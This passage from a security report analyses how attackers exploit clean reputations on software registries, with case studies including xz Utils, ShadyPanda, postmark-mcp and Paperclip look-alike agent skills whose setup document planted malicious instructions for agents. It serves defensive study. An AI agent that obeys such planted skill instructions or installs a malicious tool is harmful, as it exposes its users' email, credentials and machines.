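| Reputation lag: cheat before ratings catch up | 16.2% |

These figures measure plans rather than actions, and asking a model about a strategy may give the model the idea. Still, every seller planned to cheat at the end, when a bad rating could no longer hurt. Human sellers behave somewhat similarly. Lei and colleagues cite research by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, who found that negative feedback for eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left the site.

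The team then let sellers stake money on their claims. A seller who described a product as high-quality could deposit $8, and a buyer who suspected a lie could pay $1 to have it checked. If the claim was false, the seller lost the deposit, which turned the $6 profit into a $2 loss. Total sales rose from 357 to 462, but misdescribed products fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, or from about 13% of sales to 3%.

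A deposit deters cheating at the last sale as well as the first, because the seller can lose it immediately. Cheating earns $6 minus $8 times the chance of a successful challenge, so it earns less than the $4 from selling honestly once that chance exceeds a quarter. The deposit was much less effective when the researchers told sellers they faced a price war. Sellers then misdescribed an average of 8.0 products per run with deposits and 9.8 without.

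It would be hard to apply the same calculation to agent tools. To outweigh the strike in the earlier example, the deposit would have to exceed $15,000 if the victims were certain to discover it, and $30,000 if they discovered only half of such strikes. Few volunteers could afford that for a free tool. Buyers in the simulation could also find out a product's quality for $1, whereas someone who loses a password may never learn which tool took it.

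### Why newcomers pay when names are cheap

A bad record restrains a publisher only if it follows them to new accounts. In one of Kerr and Cohen's tests, some sellers never behaved honestly. They opened accounts, cheated and replaced the accounts, and earned more than twice as much as honest sellers under all five reputation systems.

Friedman and Resnick worked out the consequences for honest newcomers. In their model, strangers meet in pairs and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the history attached to a name. When names are permanent, players can punish a cheater at the next meeting, and almost everyone cooperates.

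If changing names is free, a cheat can avoid punishment by returning as a newcomer. One remedy is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment until they have a good record. Established players then have something to lose by changing names. The drawback is that genuine newcomers are also treated worse, although they have done nothing wrong.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can do much better than the dues in a large community with occasional mistakes or a few malicious members. If a share α of the players leaves and is replaced each round, the dues reduce the benefit of full cooperation by a fraction α / (2 − α). With 10% turnover, that is about 5%.

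On a tool registry, dues might include a low search ranking, extra review or a limit on early installs. These are reasonable precautions against attackers who keep coming back, but they are much weaker against a patient attacker, who faces them only once. To deter the $15,000 strike through dues alone, the registry would have to impose a burden of about $15,000 on every honest newcomer.

An entry fee would replace the bad treatment, but Friedman and Resnick note that a fee high enough to deter rich cheats would exclude poorer honest people. They prefer identifiers that each person can obtain only once in a given community. An intermediary would check the applicant's real identity and certify a pseudonym without seeing it, much as someone might sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Publishers could then remain anonymous, but a banned one could not get a second certificate.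 This would suit someone who publishes a privacy tool and cannot safely reveal their name.

Such an identifier would still not prevent a first attack. The players in this model always have some future business to protect because they do not know when they will leave, but a patient attacker chooses when to leave and has no business to protect after that.

### Testing a proposal to score contributors

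*ARMS* (Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed track record. It would score the security habits of people who offer code to open-source projects, to help maintainers decide how closely to examine a stranger's work. The score would combine seven security signals, adjusted for how widely others use the person's projects, how long the person has been active and how well connected they are. The paper describes the design and ways to test it, but has no measured results yet.

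Because a patient attacker does real work, the useful test is whether such a person could earn each signal honestly.

| What ARMS would measure | Could a patient attacker earn it? |
|---|---|
| Few security flaws in their code, and quick repairs | Yes, by programming carefully |
| Few dependencies with known flaws | Yes, by updating them regularly |
| Code scanning, signing, protected branches, a security policy and automated checks | Yes, mostly by changing settings in their own projects |
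| Downloads, stars and forks | Yes, by making something useful |
| Account age and time in the community | Yes, by waiting |
| Connections with other contributors | Yes, but slowly, because other people have to respond |

Connections are probably the hardest to earn, since they take time and the cooperation of real people, but someone who spends two years fixing other people's bugs will make them, whatever their motive. Protected branches would be a stronger sign if an independent person controlled the protection, because the attacker could not switch it off before attacking. But then the safety would come from the restriction, and the attacker's score would add little.

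Kalu and colleagues apply their signals to the contributor who later put a backdoor into xz Utils, a widely used compression program, and conclude that this person would have scored low. But they assess the attacker as a newcomer in 2021, more than two years before the backdoor was discovered. By then the attacker had become a co-maintainer, and a fair test would calculate the score at that point. Much of what lowered the score in 2021, such as a new account and a short public history, would have improved with time.

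They accept that no reputation system works against an insider who deliberately builds trust, but add that such attacks take a lot of resources. Their signals measure competence, and they assume good intentions. The score could be quite useful for the more common problem of a well-meaning contributor who makes dangerous mistakes, because someone who has left known flaws unfixed for months may well do it again.

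Kalu and colleagues also suggest extending ARMS to agent registries, with scores tied to particular versions and updated when someone withdraws a release. Their advice to give high-scoring contributors faster review is riskier, even though the project's normal rules would still apply. In the example of 1,000 publishers, if a registry gave faster review to everyone with 15 clean releases, about six attackers would qualify, and five of them would be the patient ones.

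## Attacks that followed a clean history

Attackers have used clean histories to reach users of Linux, browser extensions, phone apps and, since 2025, agent tools. The dates in these cases show how long each attacker behaved well, what reputation signals they had when they attacked, and how long it took anyone to notice.

### The co-maintainer of xz Utils

xz Utils is part of most Linux systems, but for years it depended on one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to help. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened next, largely from the project's mailing list and code history.

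| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless patch |
| 7 February 2022 | Collin accepts a change from Jia Tan for the first time |
| April to June 2022 | Two other people, "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens", complain about slow progress and press for a new maintainer |
| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan adds changes directly to the code |
| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a release for the first time |
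| 24 February 2024 | Jia Tan publishes version 5.6.0, which contains a hidden backdoor |
| 28 March 2024 | Andres Freund finds the backdoor and warns Debian, which goes back to an older version |
| 29 March 2024 | Freund warns the public |

Jia Tan took 14 months to get direct access to the code and waited another 14 before striking.

The 2022 complaints probably came from Sybil identities. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Collin answered one complaint by explaining that long-term mental health problems had limited his work on the project. Three weeks later he called Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". The fake accounts apparently persuaded an honest maintainer to trust the attacker more, and a score based on maximum flow would not have prevented that.

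Jia Tan's own record was good because the work was real. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) describes how Jia Tan contributed steadily, reviewed code, moved the project to GitHub and gradually took over community management. It concludes that it is still very difficult to distinguish this pattern from the conduct of an enthusiastic honest contributor. Jia Tan also signed the releases properly. Cox (2025), in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*, notes that Jia Tan used a personal key, which later helped people separate the attacker's releases from Collin's. Before the discovery, the same signatures would have shown only that the releases came from an authorised maintainer.

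*Better Analyzing Foreign Adversary Threats to Open-Source Software* (Sherman and Bibaud, 2025) points to one oddity in the public record. Jia Tan made two changes 71 minutes apart, one marked with an eastern European time zone and the other with China's, and nobody could have travelled that far in that time. But an attacker could avoid this mistake by keeping one computer set to one time zone, and nobody has established who Jia Tan was.

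Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, was not investigating Jia Tan when he found the backdoor. His public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), describes remote logins that used too much processor time and errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy of xz, then traced the problem to the project itself.

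Red Hat's systems had begun reporting memory errors earlier, on 4 March. Jia Tan responded with a supposed fix and released version 5.6.1, which contained an updated backdoor. People might have asked more questions if the fix had come from a stranger. A good reputation can therefore delay detection as well as help an attacker get in.

The lag was still only 33 days, but by then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora. Cox estimates that within a few more months it would have been running in sensitive systems worldwide.

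### ShadyPanda's browser extensions

ShadyPanda waited longer and went unnoticed for much longer. ShadyPanda is Koi Security's name for a group that published browser extensions for Chrome and Edge. According to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025), the group uploaded three of its extensions in 2018 and 2019 and later had five that worked as advertised. One of them, Clean Master, gained more than 200,000 installs and "Featured" and "Verified" status.

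In mid-2024, when the five extensions had just over 300,000 installs between them, the group released a malicious update, which both browsers installed automatically. The new code checked for instructions every hour and could run whatever the group sent, with full access to the browser. Koi published its findings around the start of December 2025, about a year and a half after the update. The stores have removed the five extensions, but this does not by itself clean browsers that already have one installed.

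The extensions that Koi describes as turning malicious in mid-2024 had 300,000 installs, which is the relevant figure for the reach of the attack that built trust first. It may be too high, because The Hacker News says the group might have inflated its download counts. The 4.3 million infected users reported in headlines include about four million from a separate operation, in which five other Edge extensions from the same publisher collected browsing data. The Hacker News dates these extensions to around 2023 and attributes three million of the installs to one of them, WeTab. WeTab's publisher denies the findings, according to Information Age.

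Koi also linked the group to two quicker schemes, one in 2023 that used 145 extensions to collect unearned sales commissions and one in early 2024 that redirected web searches. Information Age reports that users often complained about these extensions and that they disappeared from the stores within months. The trusted extensions stayed in the stores far longer after they turned malicious. Their better record may have helped, but so may the type of attack, since people notice redirected searches but rarely notice someone copying their browsing history.

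Koi presents all this as a plan to build trust and then exploit it. The dates also fit a publisher who ran honest extensions for years and then found a more profitable use for them. Such a publisher would not have to wait to build trust, because they would already have a clean record when they decided to exploit it. The difference hardly matters to a user who received the update, but it matters more to a registry, because screening new publishers for bad intentions would not stop someone who had none at the time.

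### iRecorder and the limits of guessing at motives

ESET (2023), a security company that helps Google check apps, described a similar case on Google Play more cautiously. The developer of iRecorder, an Android screen recorder, uploaded a clean version on 19 September 2021. A malicious version, most likely 1.3.8, followed in August 2022. It could record sound through the microphone and copy files from the phone. By March 2023 the app had more than 50,000 installs. Google removed it after an alert from ESET, which published its report in May 2023, so the malicious code went undetected for at most about nine months.

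The update required no new permissions. Users had already granted access to the microphone and files, which a screen recorder needs. An attacker who chooses a tool that needs dangerous permissions for its normal work can therefore get them approved during the clean period without raising suspicion. An email server for agents offers the same opportunity.

ESET found no evidence showing whether the developer had planned the attack from the start or someone else had introduced the code later. The developer's other apps were clean. ESET lists one of the servers that controlled the malware as first seen on 5 October 2021, 16 days after the first upload. The date hints at an early plan, but server addresses change hands, and ESET does not draw that conclusion. ESET describes a wait of almost a year before a malicious update as rare.

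### Packages set to fail years later

An attacker can also build the delay into the code itself. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes 12 packages that one account published in 2023 and 2024 on NuGet, the main registry for Microsoft's .NET platform. Three had no malicious code. The other nine worked as advertised, but each contained about 20 lines of sabotage among thousands of lines of useful code. In most of the nine, those lines would start crashing applications at random only after a set date, either 8 August 2027 or 29 November 2028.

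Until those dates, users would have had nothing to complain about, so the lack of complaints was not evidence that the packages were safe. A short test run would have found nothing either. But the harmful code is in the package the whole time, where anyone can read it, which is a weakness of this method for the attacker. The security company Socket, where Pandya works, reported the packages to NuGet on 5 November 2025, 21 months before the first trigger date. In contrast, a reviewer who read an early version of iRecorder would have found nothing harmful, because that version was clean.

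One of the nine packages targeted industrial control systems and began causing random failures as soon as someone installed it. It still went unreported for at least ten months. Engineers could easily have mistaken the failures for faulty hardware. The nine packages had 9,488 downloads in total, and NuGet has since removed them, according to SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages*.

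Anyone who looked up the account would have found the three harmless packages, all of them working software. The attacker also listed different author names on the malicious packages, which made them harder to connect. An account's clean packages are weak evidence that its other packages are safe, because a harmless package takes an attacker little effort and makes the next one look more trustworthy.

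### postmark-mcp: fifteen versions in two days

Release records contradict the common account that the publisher of postmark-mcp, an email server, kept it clean for several months before it began copying users' messages to an outside address. Koi Security, which discovered the copying, wrote that the tool worked flawlessly for 15 versions and that a tool like this "can be completely legitimate for months". BeyondMachines turned that general remark into a claim about postmark-mcp itself.

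| Source | What it records |
|---|---|
| Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) | Version 1.0.0 appeared on npm on 15 September 2025, and version 1.0.18 on 17 September |
| The Hacker News | Version 1.0.16, the first malicious one, appeared on 17 September |
| ReversingLabs | A malware report on version 1.0.9 came 11 days after that version's release |
| OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) | The public malware database listed the package on 26 September, as malicious from version 1.0.16 |

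If the ReversingLabs report came at about the same time as the OSV entry, version 1.0.9 also dates from around 15 September, and the clean period on npm lasted about two days. The public learned of the attack on 25 September, eight days after it began. By then the publisher had deleted the package, but installed copies would have kept forwarding email.

An honest developer is much less likely to turn malicious within two days than over several years, which weakens Koi's speculation that one might have run into money trouble or accepted a bribe. The short timescale also shows the danger of measuring a track record in releases. In the worked example of 1,000 publishers, fifteen clean releases were reassuring only because impatient attackers had a real chance of striking at each one. Someone who publishes fifteen versions in two days, before the tool has many users, has passed up very little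 opportunity to do harm.

The publisher also looked trustworthy in other ways. Koi describes them as a software engineer from Paris who used a real name and had legitimate projects on GitHub, and Snyk found that the same account owned 31 other npm packages. The server copied the name and code of an official project by Postmark, an email delivery company. Postmark said it had never published its server on npm, so anyone could take the name. Much of the trust probably came from that name. A registry that checked who controls a name could have prevented this part of the deception, but an identity check alone might not have if the publisher was using their own name.

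Nobody knows how many people the attack affected. The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* puts the number of users at 15,000, about nine times that total. Koi guessed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and estimated that 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Even 1,643 may greatly overstate the reach, because at the rate Tenable measured for empty releases on npm, 17 releases would collect about 2,300 downloads without any real users.

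### The Paperclip look-alikes

In July 2026 another attacker imitated Paperclip, a popular AI tool whose developers publish a set of skills. Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes the attacker's activity under the name Karli on Vercel's skills.sh directory and the Python registry PyPI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The account appears, sets up a GitHub organisation with a name close to Paperclip's, and copies the real project |
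| 5 July | skills.sh shows the first installs of the copied skills, which are still clean |
| 11 July | The attacker adds malicious instructions to the skills, which are eighth on the trending list that day |
| 13 July | The attacker publishes a malicious package on PyPI, and defenders spot it in under two hours |
| 20 July | A second PyPI package lasts less than an hour before defenders spot it |
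| 1 August | Zenity finds the skills, which are still trending |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove them within 12 hours of Zenity's report |

The attacker prepared for nine days and struck only six days after the first installs. On 5 July, three days after the account appeared, one skill already showed 2,264 installs, more than twice the 1,000 that Vercel's find-skills tells agents to look for.

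By the time they were removed, the listings showed more than 1.7 million installs in total. Zenity warns that these were not unique users, because the directory counts installs and many of the skills directed agents to other skills in the group. Several skills each showed nearly 300,000 installs, many of which may have been on the same machines.

Most of the installs came after the attack began. The trending list for 11 July showed 46,600 installs across six skills. If that covered a single day, and the skills had as many installs on each of the previous six days, the total would have been about 326,000, less than a fifth of the final figure. ShadyPanda used a clean history to collect users and then attacked them through an update. In this case, the clean history mainly helped the skills gain their first installs and reach the trending list, which then brought in new victims for three weeks.

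The skills went undetected for 21 days after they turned malicious, while the PyPI packages lasted a couple of hours at most. Better monitoring could explain part of the gap, since independent researchers and automated systems watch PyPI closely. The attack's visibility could explain part of it too. The packages contained recognisable malicious code from the start, whereas the skills' main files described legitimate tasks and the harmful step was in a separate setup document that an agent would open only when it needed to install Paperclip. The skills' earlier clean listing could also have contributed, since the clean copies had been on skills.sh for six days before that document changed.

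### Years in older stores, days for agent tools

| Case | Preparation | Reach | Signals held at the strike | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadyPanda's five extensions | About five to six years for the oldest three | Just over 300,000 installs | Two store marks and over 200,000 installs for Clean Master | About a year and a half |
| NuGet packages with delayed triggers | From release in 2023–24 to triggers in 2027–28 | 9,488 downloads, including the package that did not wait | Working code and three honest packages | None: found 21 months before the first trigger |
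| xz Utils | 28 months | Test versions of Debian and Fedora | Co-maintainer status, signed releases and two years of useful work | 33 days |
| iRecorder | 11 months | Over 50,000 installs by March 2023 | A clean record and other clean apps | At most nine months |
| Paperclip look-alikes | Nine days | 1.7 million displayed installs, not unique users | A familiar name and a place on the trending list | 21 days |
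| postmark-mcp | Two days | 1,643 downloads | A familiar name, 15 clean versions and 31 other packages | Eight days |

The two attacks on agent tools took days to prepare, while the others took, or were planned to take, months or years. One reason is that most competing tools have so little track record that an attacker can look established within a week. Both attackers also used a known name and copied working code, so they didn't have to build a useful tool or find an audience for it.

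The contrast is partly due to MCP being new, however. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, so no MCP server could have had a five-year record by 2026. The short cases show that attackers have not needed a long wait, but they do not rule out attackers who are still waiting. One who started in 2025 and planned to wait three years would still be publishing clean updates.

A short wait can also work on an older registry. postmark-mcp was on npm, and Microsoft (2026) describes an even quicker attack there in June 2026. The attacker published a clean copy of dayjs, a library with 57 million downloads a week, under the name easy-day-js. A malicious version followed within about a day. The packages that spread the attack required the clean version or any later compatible one, so npm gave users the malicious release. The clean version was there so that anyone who looked up the exact version named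 in the requirement would find harmless code, not to build a reputation.

A registry or a cautious user could block attackers who wait only briefly by refusing any tool less than 30 days old. That would have excluded postmark-mcp, which lasted about ten days, and the Paperclip look-alikes, which vanished 28 days after their first installs. It would not have stopped the xz Utils, iRecorder or ShadyPanda attacks. Attackers could adapt by waiting 31 days, which takes almost no work if they have copied someone else's working tool. The rule would still give the company whose tool was copied a month to notice.

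Attackers who prepared for longer did not reliably go undetected for longer. Jia Tan worked for 28 months, and the xz backdoor was discovered after 33 days. iRecorder had a clean history of 11 months before an attack that may have lasted nine months. How the malicious code behaves and who happens to run it probably matter more. The xz backdoor was discovered because it slowed down logins on the computer of a developer who investigated the delay.

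### What a list of cases leaves out

These cases cannot show how likely a publisher with a good record is to turn malicious, because they leave out the publishers with similar records who never attacked. If one publisher attacked out of 100 with five clean years and a "Featured" badge, the rate would be 1%, but out of 10,000 it would be 0.01%. A user deciding whether to trust such a publisher needs that rate, which can't be calculated from attacks alone.

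The table also omits attacks that nobody has found, including any that have been running for years, so detection lags look shorter than they are. It also omits attackers who have not struck yet. Cybersecurity Help's *DarkSpectre browser extension campaigns compromise over 8.8M users worldwide* summarises a later Koi investigation that connected ShadyPanda to a larger operation and identified 85 dormant "sleeper" extensions. These extensions still behaved well, so there would have been little reason to single them out without their links to known malware.

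Security companies discovered most of these attacks, and they can sell more protection when an attack seems widespread and frightening. Koi's report on postmark-mcp, for example, also promotes Koi's own product for blocking such packages. Snyk and OSV recorded the attack too, so the promotion is no reason to doubt that it happened. But the release dates and code samples in such reports deserve more weight than the estimates of harm. Zenity set a better example by warning readers about its own 1.7 million figure.

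*A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) takes a more systematic approach, starting from every npm malware advisory in GitHub's database from April 2023 to 27 September 2026. It counts an attack only if npm removed a malicious release and the package already had at least three apparently clean versions, each at least 30 days old, when the first malicious release appeared. The 30-day rule separates established packages from those that were malicious almost from the start, which helps in studying how attackers take over honest projects, often with stolen credentials. But these criteria would exclude postmark-mcp, which had fifteen clean versions in two days, and easy-day-js, which had one. A count of agent-tool attacks by publishers who deliberately built trust first would need a much shorter threshold, and someone would still have to work out in each case whether the publisher had changed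 hands, changed their mind or intended the attack all along.

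## Reputation bought or stolen from an honest publisher

An attacker can take over another publisher's clean history instead of building one. Registries attach installs, ratings and badges to a tool's listing, so whoever takes over the listing gets them too. On the Chrome Web Store, an extension that changes hands keeps its ID, reviews and rating, and its users keep receiving updates, according to extension developer Stefan Van Damme (2022), who was advising another developer on a planned transfer. An attacker can get control with the publisher's agreement, usually by paying for it, or by stealing the publisher's account.

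### A package given away

The attacker who took over event-stream, a JavaScript package on npm, paid nothing for it. Dominic Tarr had written the package for fun and had not used it for years. A stranger emailed him offering to maintain it, and he handed it over, according to Node Weekly's copy of the GitHub discussion. In November 2018, event-stream had more than 1.5 million downloads a week, and over 1,600 other packages depended on it, according to CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*.

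On 9 September 2018 the new maintainer made event-stream depend on another package, flatmap-stream. Snyk found that a harmless version of flatmap-stream had appeared a month earlier. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains that version 0.1.1 contained encrypted code that worked only inside Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. The code stole the keys of accounts holding more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. npm's security team learned of the attack on 26 November, 78 days after the new maintainer added the dependency, and by then Copay had shipped the code to its users.

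In his *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018), Tarr wrote that a maintainer gets "literally nothing" from a popular package, and that sharing publishing rights with helpful strangers had long been normal. This stranger had seemed to be trying to help. Tarr earned nothing from the package, so the threat of losing future business did not apply to him.

### What installed users cost

*Google and Mozilla are failing to support browser extension developers* (Armin, 2019) puts the usual offer to buy a browser extension at $0.10 to $0.30 per user. At that rate, an extension with 10,000 users would cost $1,000 to $3,000.

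Some companies pay developers to add code to their extensions instead of buying the extensions. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that Infatica, a company that routes its customers' web traffic through other people's browsers, paid developers $15 to $45 a month for every 1,000 active users if they added its code. The developer of ModHeader, an extension with over 400,000 users, accepted a deal worth at least $1,500 a month after ten years of failing to make money from it. When users complained within days, he removed the code. Krebs also reported that more than 100,000 of about 150,000 Chrome extensions had gone over two years without an update, so many owners might have welcomed an offer.

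Some extension developers refuse to sell. The developer of Hover Zoom+ told Changelog, in *Chrome extension devs get hit up incessantly with monetization proposals*, that he keeps maintaining the extension mainly because he does not trust anyone else to refuse such offers. He added that his job pays well enough for him to ignore them.

The table lists four takeovers in which the previous owner gave up control willingly.

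| Tool | Price | Reach | What the new owner did |
|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream (2018) | Nothing | 1.5 million weekly downloads | Tried to steal from large Bitcoin accounts |
| Display Widgets (2017) | $15,000 | 200,000 installs | Inserted advertising for payday loans |
| Essential Plugin (2025) | Six figures | More than 30 plugins with hundreds of thousands of installs | Added a backdoor |
| QuickLens (2026) | Not public | 7,000 users | Ran code from a remote server on every page |

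Display Widgets, a plugin for the website software WordPress, sold for 7.5 cents per install. The Essential Plugin price is harder to compare because it also covered a business with paying customers.

A buyer can turn an extension malicious within weeks, as happened with QuickLens, a Chrome extension for searching with images. Its developer listed it for sale on 11 October 2025, two days after publishing it. According to The Hacker News (2026), the owner's address on the store page changed on 1 February 2026, and the malicious update followed 16 days later. The extension kept working as before, and the harmful code never appeared in its files because it came from the attacker's server. ShotBird, a screenshot extension by the same developer, had earned Google's "Featured" badge a year before it also changed owners and became malicious.

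The Essential Plugin buyer waited longer but also did no honest work first. Austin Ginder, who maintains WordPress sites for clients, traced the purchase in *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor* (2026). The sellers had been building plugins since about 2015, and their revenue had fallen by 35% to 45% when they put the business on Flippa, a public marketplace for online companies. The buyer, known only as "Kris", had a background in search marketing, cryptocurrency and online gambling. The new account's first code change, on 8 August 2025, contained the backdoor, and the accompanying note described the change as a compatibility check.

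The backdoor did nothing for eight months. On 5 and 6 April 2026, it began adding spam to websites, visible only to Google's crawler. WordPress.org closed 31 plugins on 7 April. WordPress.org also forced an update on existing users, but Ginder found that the update did not remove the spam code from sites that already had it.

Buying an agent tool might be cheaper still. If skills sold at 2019 extension prices, one that met the 1,000-install threshold in Vercel's find-skills would cost $100 to $300. This is a guess, because none of these sales involved a skill or an MCP server. John Tuckner, who founded a browser-security company, bought the extension "Website Blocker" for $50 plus a $5 transfer fee. In CyberScoop's *Browser extension sales, updates pose hidden threat to enterprises*, he said that his new code reached its users within hours of being submitted. His update redirected one web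 address to a music video, but the same permission would have let him redirect a company's login page.

### A good name as property

The economist Steven Tadelis studied this kind of trade in *What's in a Name?* (1999). In his model, a firm's only asset is its name, and customers can see the name's history but not whether the owner has changed. Retiring owners can sell their firms' names to newcomers. Tadelis proved that good names always sell, and that the buyers cannot all be good firms. If only good firms bought them, customers would fully trust any firm with a good name, so a bad firm would profit from buying one too.

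Being able to sell a name eases Kerr and Cohen's exit problem, because a publisher who cheated just before leaving would destroy something they could have sold. In Tadelis's 2002 paper, the prospect of a sale gives older owners as much reason to behave well as younger ones.

The consequence is worse for agent tools, because an attacker can gain much more from a good name than an honest publisher can. In Tadelis's model, bad firms do poor work but gain no more from a name than good firms do. In the earlier example, a tool with 10,000 users was worth $2,000 to an honest publisher and $15,000 to an attacker, so the attacker can outbid every honest buyer and still make a large profit. A seller who takes the highest offer will therefore tend to pick the most dangerous buyer, and may never find out.

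Making the sale visible would help new users, who could treat the tool as unproven. It would do less for existing users, because the attacker already has access to their machines through automatic updates. Those users would need to see the notice and act on it before the next release, which gave QuickLens users 16 days.

### Taking the account

A single stolen account can give an attacker wide reach. On 31 March 2026 an attacker used the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests, to publish two malicious versions. These installed a program that gave the attacker remote control of the machine. According to Datadog Security Labs, axios had over 100 million downloads a week and 174,000 packages depended on it.

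The attacker targeted the maintainer directly, using impersonation, a fake Slack workspace and a video meeting to get malware onto the maintainer's computer, according to a post-mortem quoted by Openwall (2026). The attacker then took the npm login and, according to United Nations University's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon*, changed the account's email address. The project had published an earlier release through trusted publishing, but the stolen login offered another way to publish.

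npm removed the versions after about three hours. VentureBeat reported that the security company Huntress saw the first infection 89 seconds after the release and confirmed at least 135 compromised systems among its customers. The full number is unknown. At 100 million downloads a week, an average three-hour window would see about 1.8 million, but many of those would have been for older, clean versions. A patient attacker would need many years to build a library this popular, if they managed it at all.

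Attackers also look for credentials that publishers have left exposed and names they have abandoned. In one case, they extracted a GitHub token from a publicly distributed program. In another, known as MavenGate, expired web domains and abandoned GitHub usernames could give attackers control of the packages tied to them. Account theft has also continued. In November, Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck* (2026) reported that attackers had used compromised maintainer accounts to release a backdoor in two related products.

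### How often each method occurs

*A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* (2025), by the professional open-source maintainer Filippo Valsorda, records how attackers first got unauthorised access in every case he could find from those two years. It leaves out packages that were malicious from the start, flaws in package managers, abuse of registries for other purposes, and attacks on software that no other software depends on. That leaves 18 entries, some of which cover several linked projects.

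| Root cause | Clear cases | Uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 5 | 0 |
| Automated GitHub workflows that strangers could exploit | 5 | 0 |
| Stolen or exposed long-lived credentials | 2 | 3 |
| Control handed to the attacker | 2 | 1 |
| Lapsed domains and usernames | 1 | 0 |

The lottie-player case appears in two rows because it could have involved either a stolen credential or a handover. Phishing worked even against a maintainer who used two-factor codes, and Valsorda recommends passkeys, which a fake website cannot capture. He counts a phishing campaign against Rust developers among the five, although it is unclear whether it succeeded.

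Handovers account for 2 of the 18 cases (11%), or 3 (17%) if lottie-player was one. In the two clear cases, the xz Utils attacker worked for years to gain the maintainer's trust, while the polyfill.io attacker bought the project's domain and GitHub organisation. Only one case in 18, about 6%, therefore clearly involved a newcomer who earned a role in someone else's project. With so few cases, one correction can change these shares a lot, as when Valsorda moved a group of linked attacks from the handover row to the workflow row in April 2026 and cut the clear handovers from three to two.

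The survey is good evidence that attackers who take over established open-source libraries usually break in without the owner's consent. It cannot show how often attackers build a reputation with their own tools, because its selection rule excludes tools like postmark-mcp. The survey also leaves out most browser extensions and WordPress plugins, which owners seem to sell more often.

### What registries do when a tool changes hands

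A registry that learns that a tool has changed owners could notify users, withdraw any badge, reset the tool's counts, or review the new owner's first release as it would one from an unknown publisher. The main extension and plugin stores do little of this.

| Store | Check on the transfer | What existing users see |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome Web Store | The owner requests the transfer | New contact details on the listing, but no message |
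| Microsoft Edge Add-ons | Both parties confirm it, usually over about three weeks | The old owner's name until the new owner's first update |
| WordPress.org | None for most plugins with under 10,000 users; an emailed request for larger ones | No message |

These checks guard against a forged request, but a real sale passes them because the seller does want to transfer the tool. Microsoft advises new owners to publish an update promptly so that the listing shows the right name. The first sign of a sale on the page could therefore appear at the same time as a malicious release.

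WordPress.org's handbook page *Transferring Your Plugin to a New Owner* says that staff approve most transfer requests for larger plugins. In *Notify users of changes to plugin ownership*, a user named ianatkins asked in 2020 for users to be told when a plugin changes owner, and Ginder found that there were still no such notices in April 2026. A member of the plugin team supported the idea but expected to catch "maybe half" of the changes. When someone sells a whole company, the buyer also gets its account, and nothing changes on the registry. The MCP Registry would have the same problem, because it recognises whoever controls the GitHub account or domain.

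Since June 2026, WordPress.org has held every plugin release for a few hours while several AI models and a malware scanner examine the changes. This check does not depend on WordPress.org noticing that a plugin has been sold. *Protect The Shire* (2026), which announced the policy, mentions the Essential Plugin sale as one of the attacks that led to it. *Automated security review for plugin releases* reports that on 28 July the system caught a backdoor in a plugin with about 20,000 installs, before any site received it through an update.

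In August 2026, *Chrome Web Store updates* (Bay, 2026) announced that Google would retire the store's "Featured" badge later that year and base ratings more on recent reviews. Good reviews earned by a previous owner will then lose influence sooner, but a new owner who attacks within the first two weeks will still benefit from them. Users who want a warning can install *Under New Management*, a Chrome Web Store extension with about 9,000 users that checks whether the developer details of their other extensions have changed.

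Stricter rules would also burden people who rescue abandoned projects. WordPress.org already expects them to try to reach the old developer, review all the code and document the new ownership, according to *Take Over an Existing Plugin*. If the registry also reset the install count, a plugin with 50,000 users would drop to the bottom of the search results when a volunteer adopted it. Some volunteers would then not adopt plugins, and known security flaws would stay unfixed. Sellers would also have more reason to hand over the whole account quietly, so the penalty would fall mostly on honest people who reported the change. A notice and a careful review of the first release seem better, since they would delay an honest adopter by perhaps a few days.

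### How purchase limits the value of waiting

Suppose a registry requires a year of clean history before it relaxes its checks. In the earlier example, an attacker spends $500 a month maintaining a tool, or $6,000 a year. But at $0.10 to $0.30 per user, the attacker could buy a tool with 10,000 users and a year of history for $1,000 to $3,000. The requirement can never cost the attacker more than the cheapest tool that already meets it. At these prices, buying becomes cheaper than waiting after two to six months, and requiring a longer history adds almost nothing to the attacker's cost.

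A longer age requirement might push prices up, because fewer tools would qualify. But so many extensions have been abandoned for years that old ones are not scarce. Restarting the waiting period at each transfer would make buyers wait too, and a 30-day restart would have delayed the QuickLens update. That restart would not have stopped the Essential Plugin buyer, whose first release came 88 days after the new account appeared. Restarting the period also cannot affect someone who buys or steals an entire account, because the registry records no transfer.

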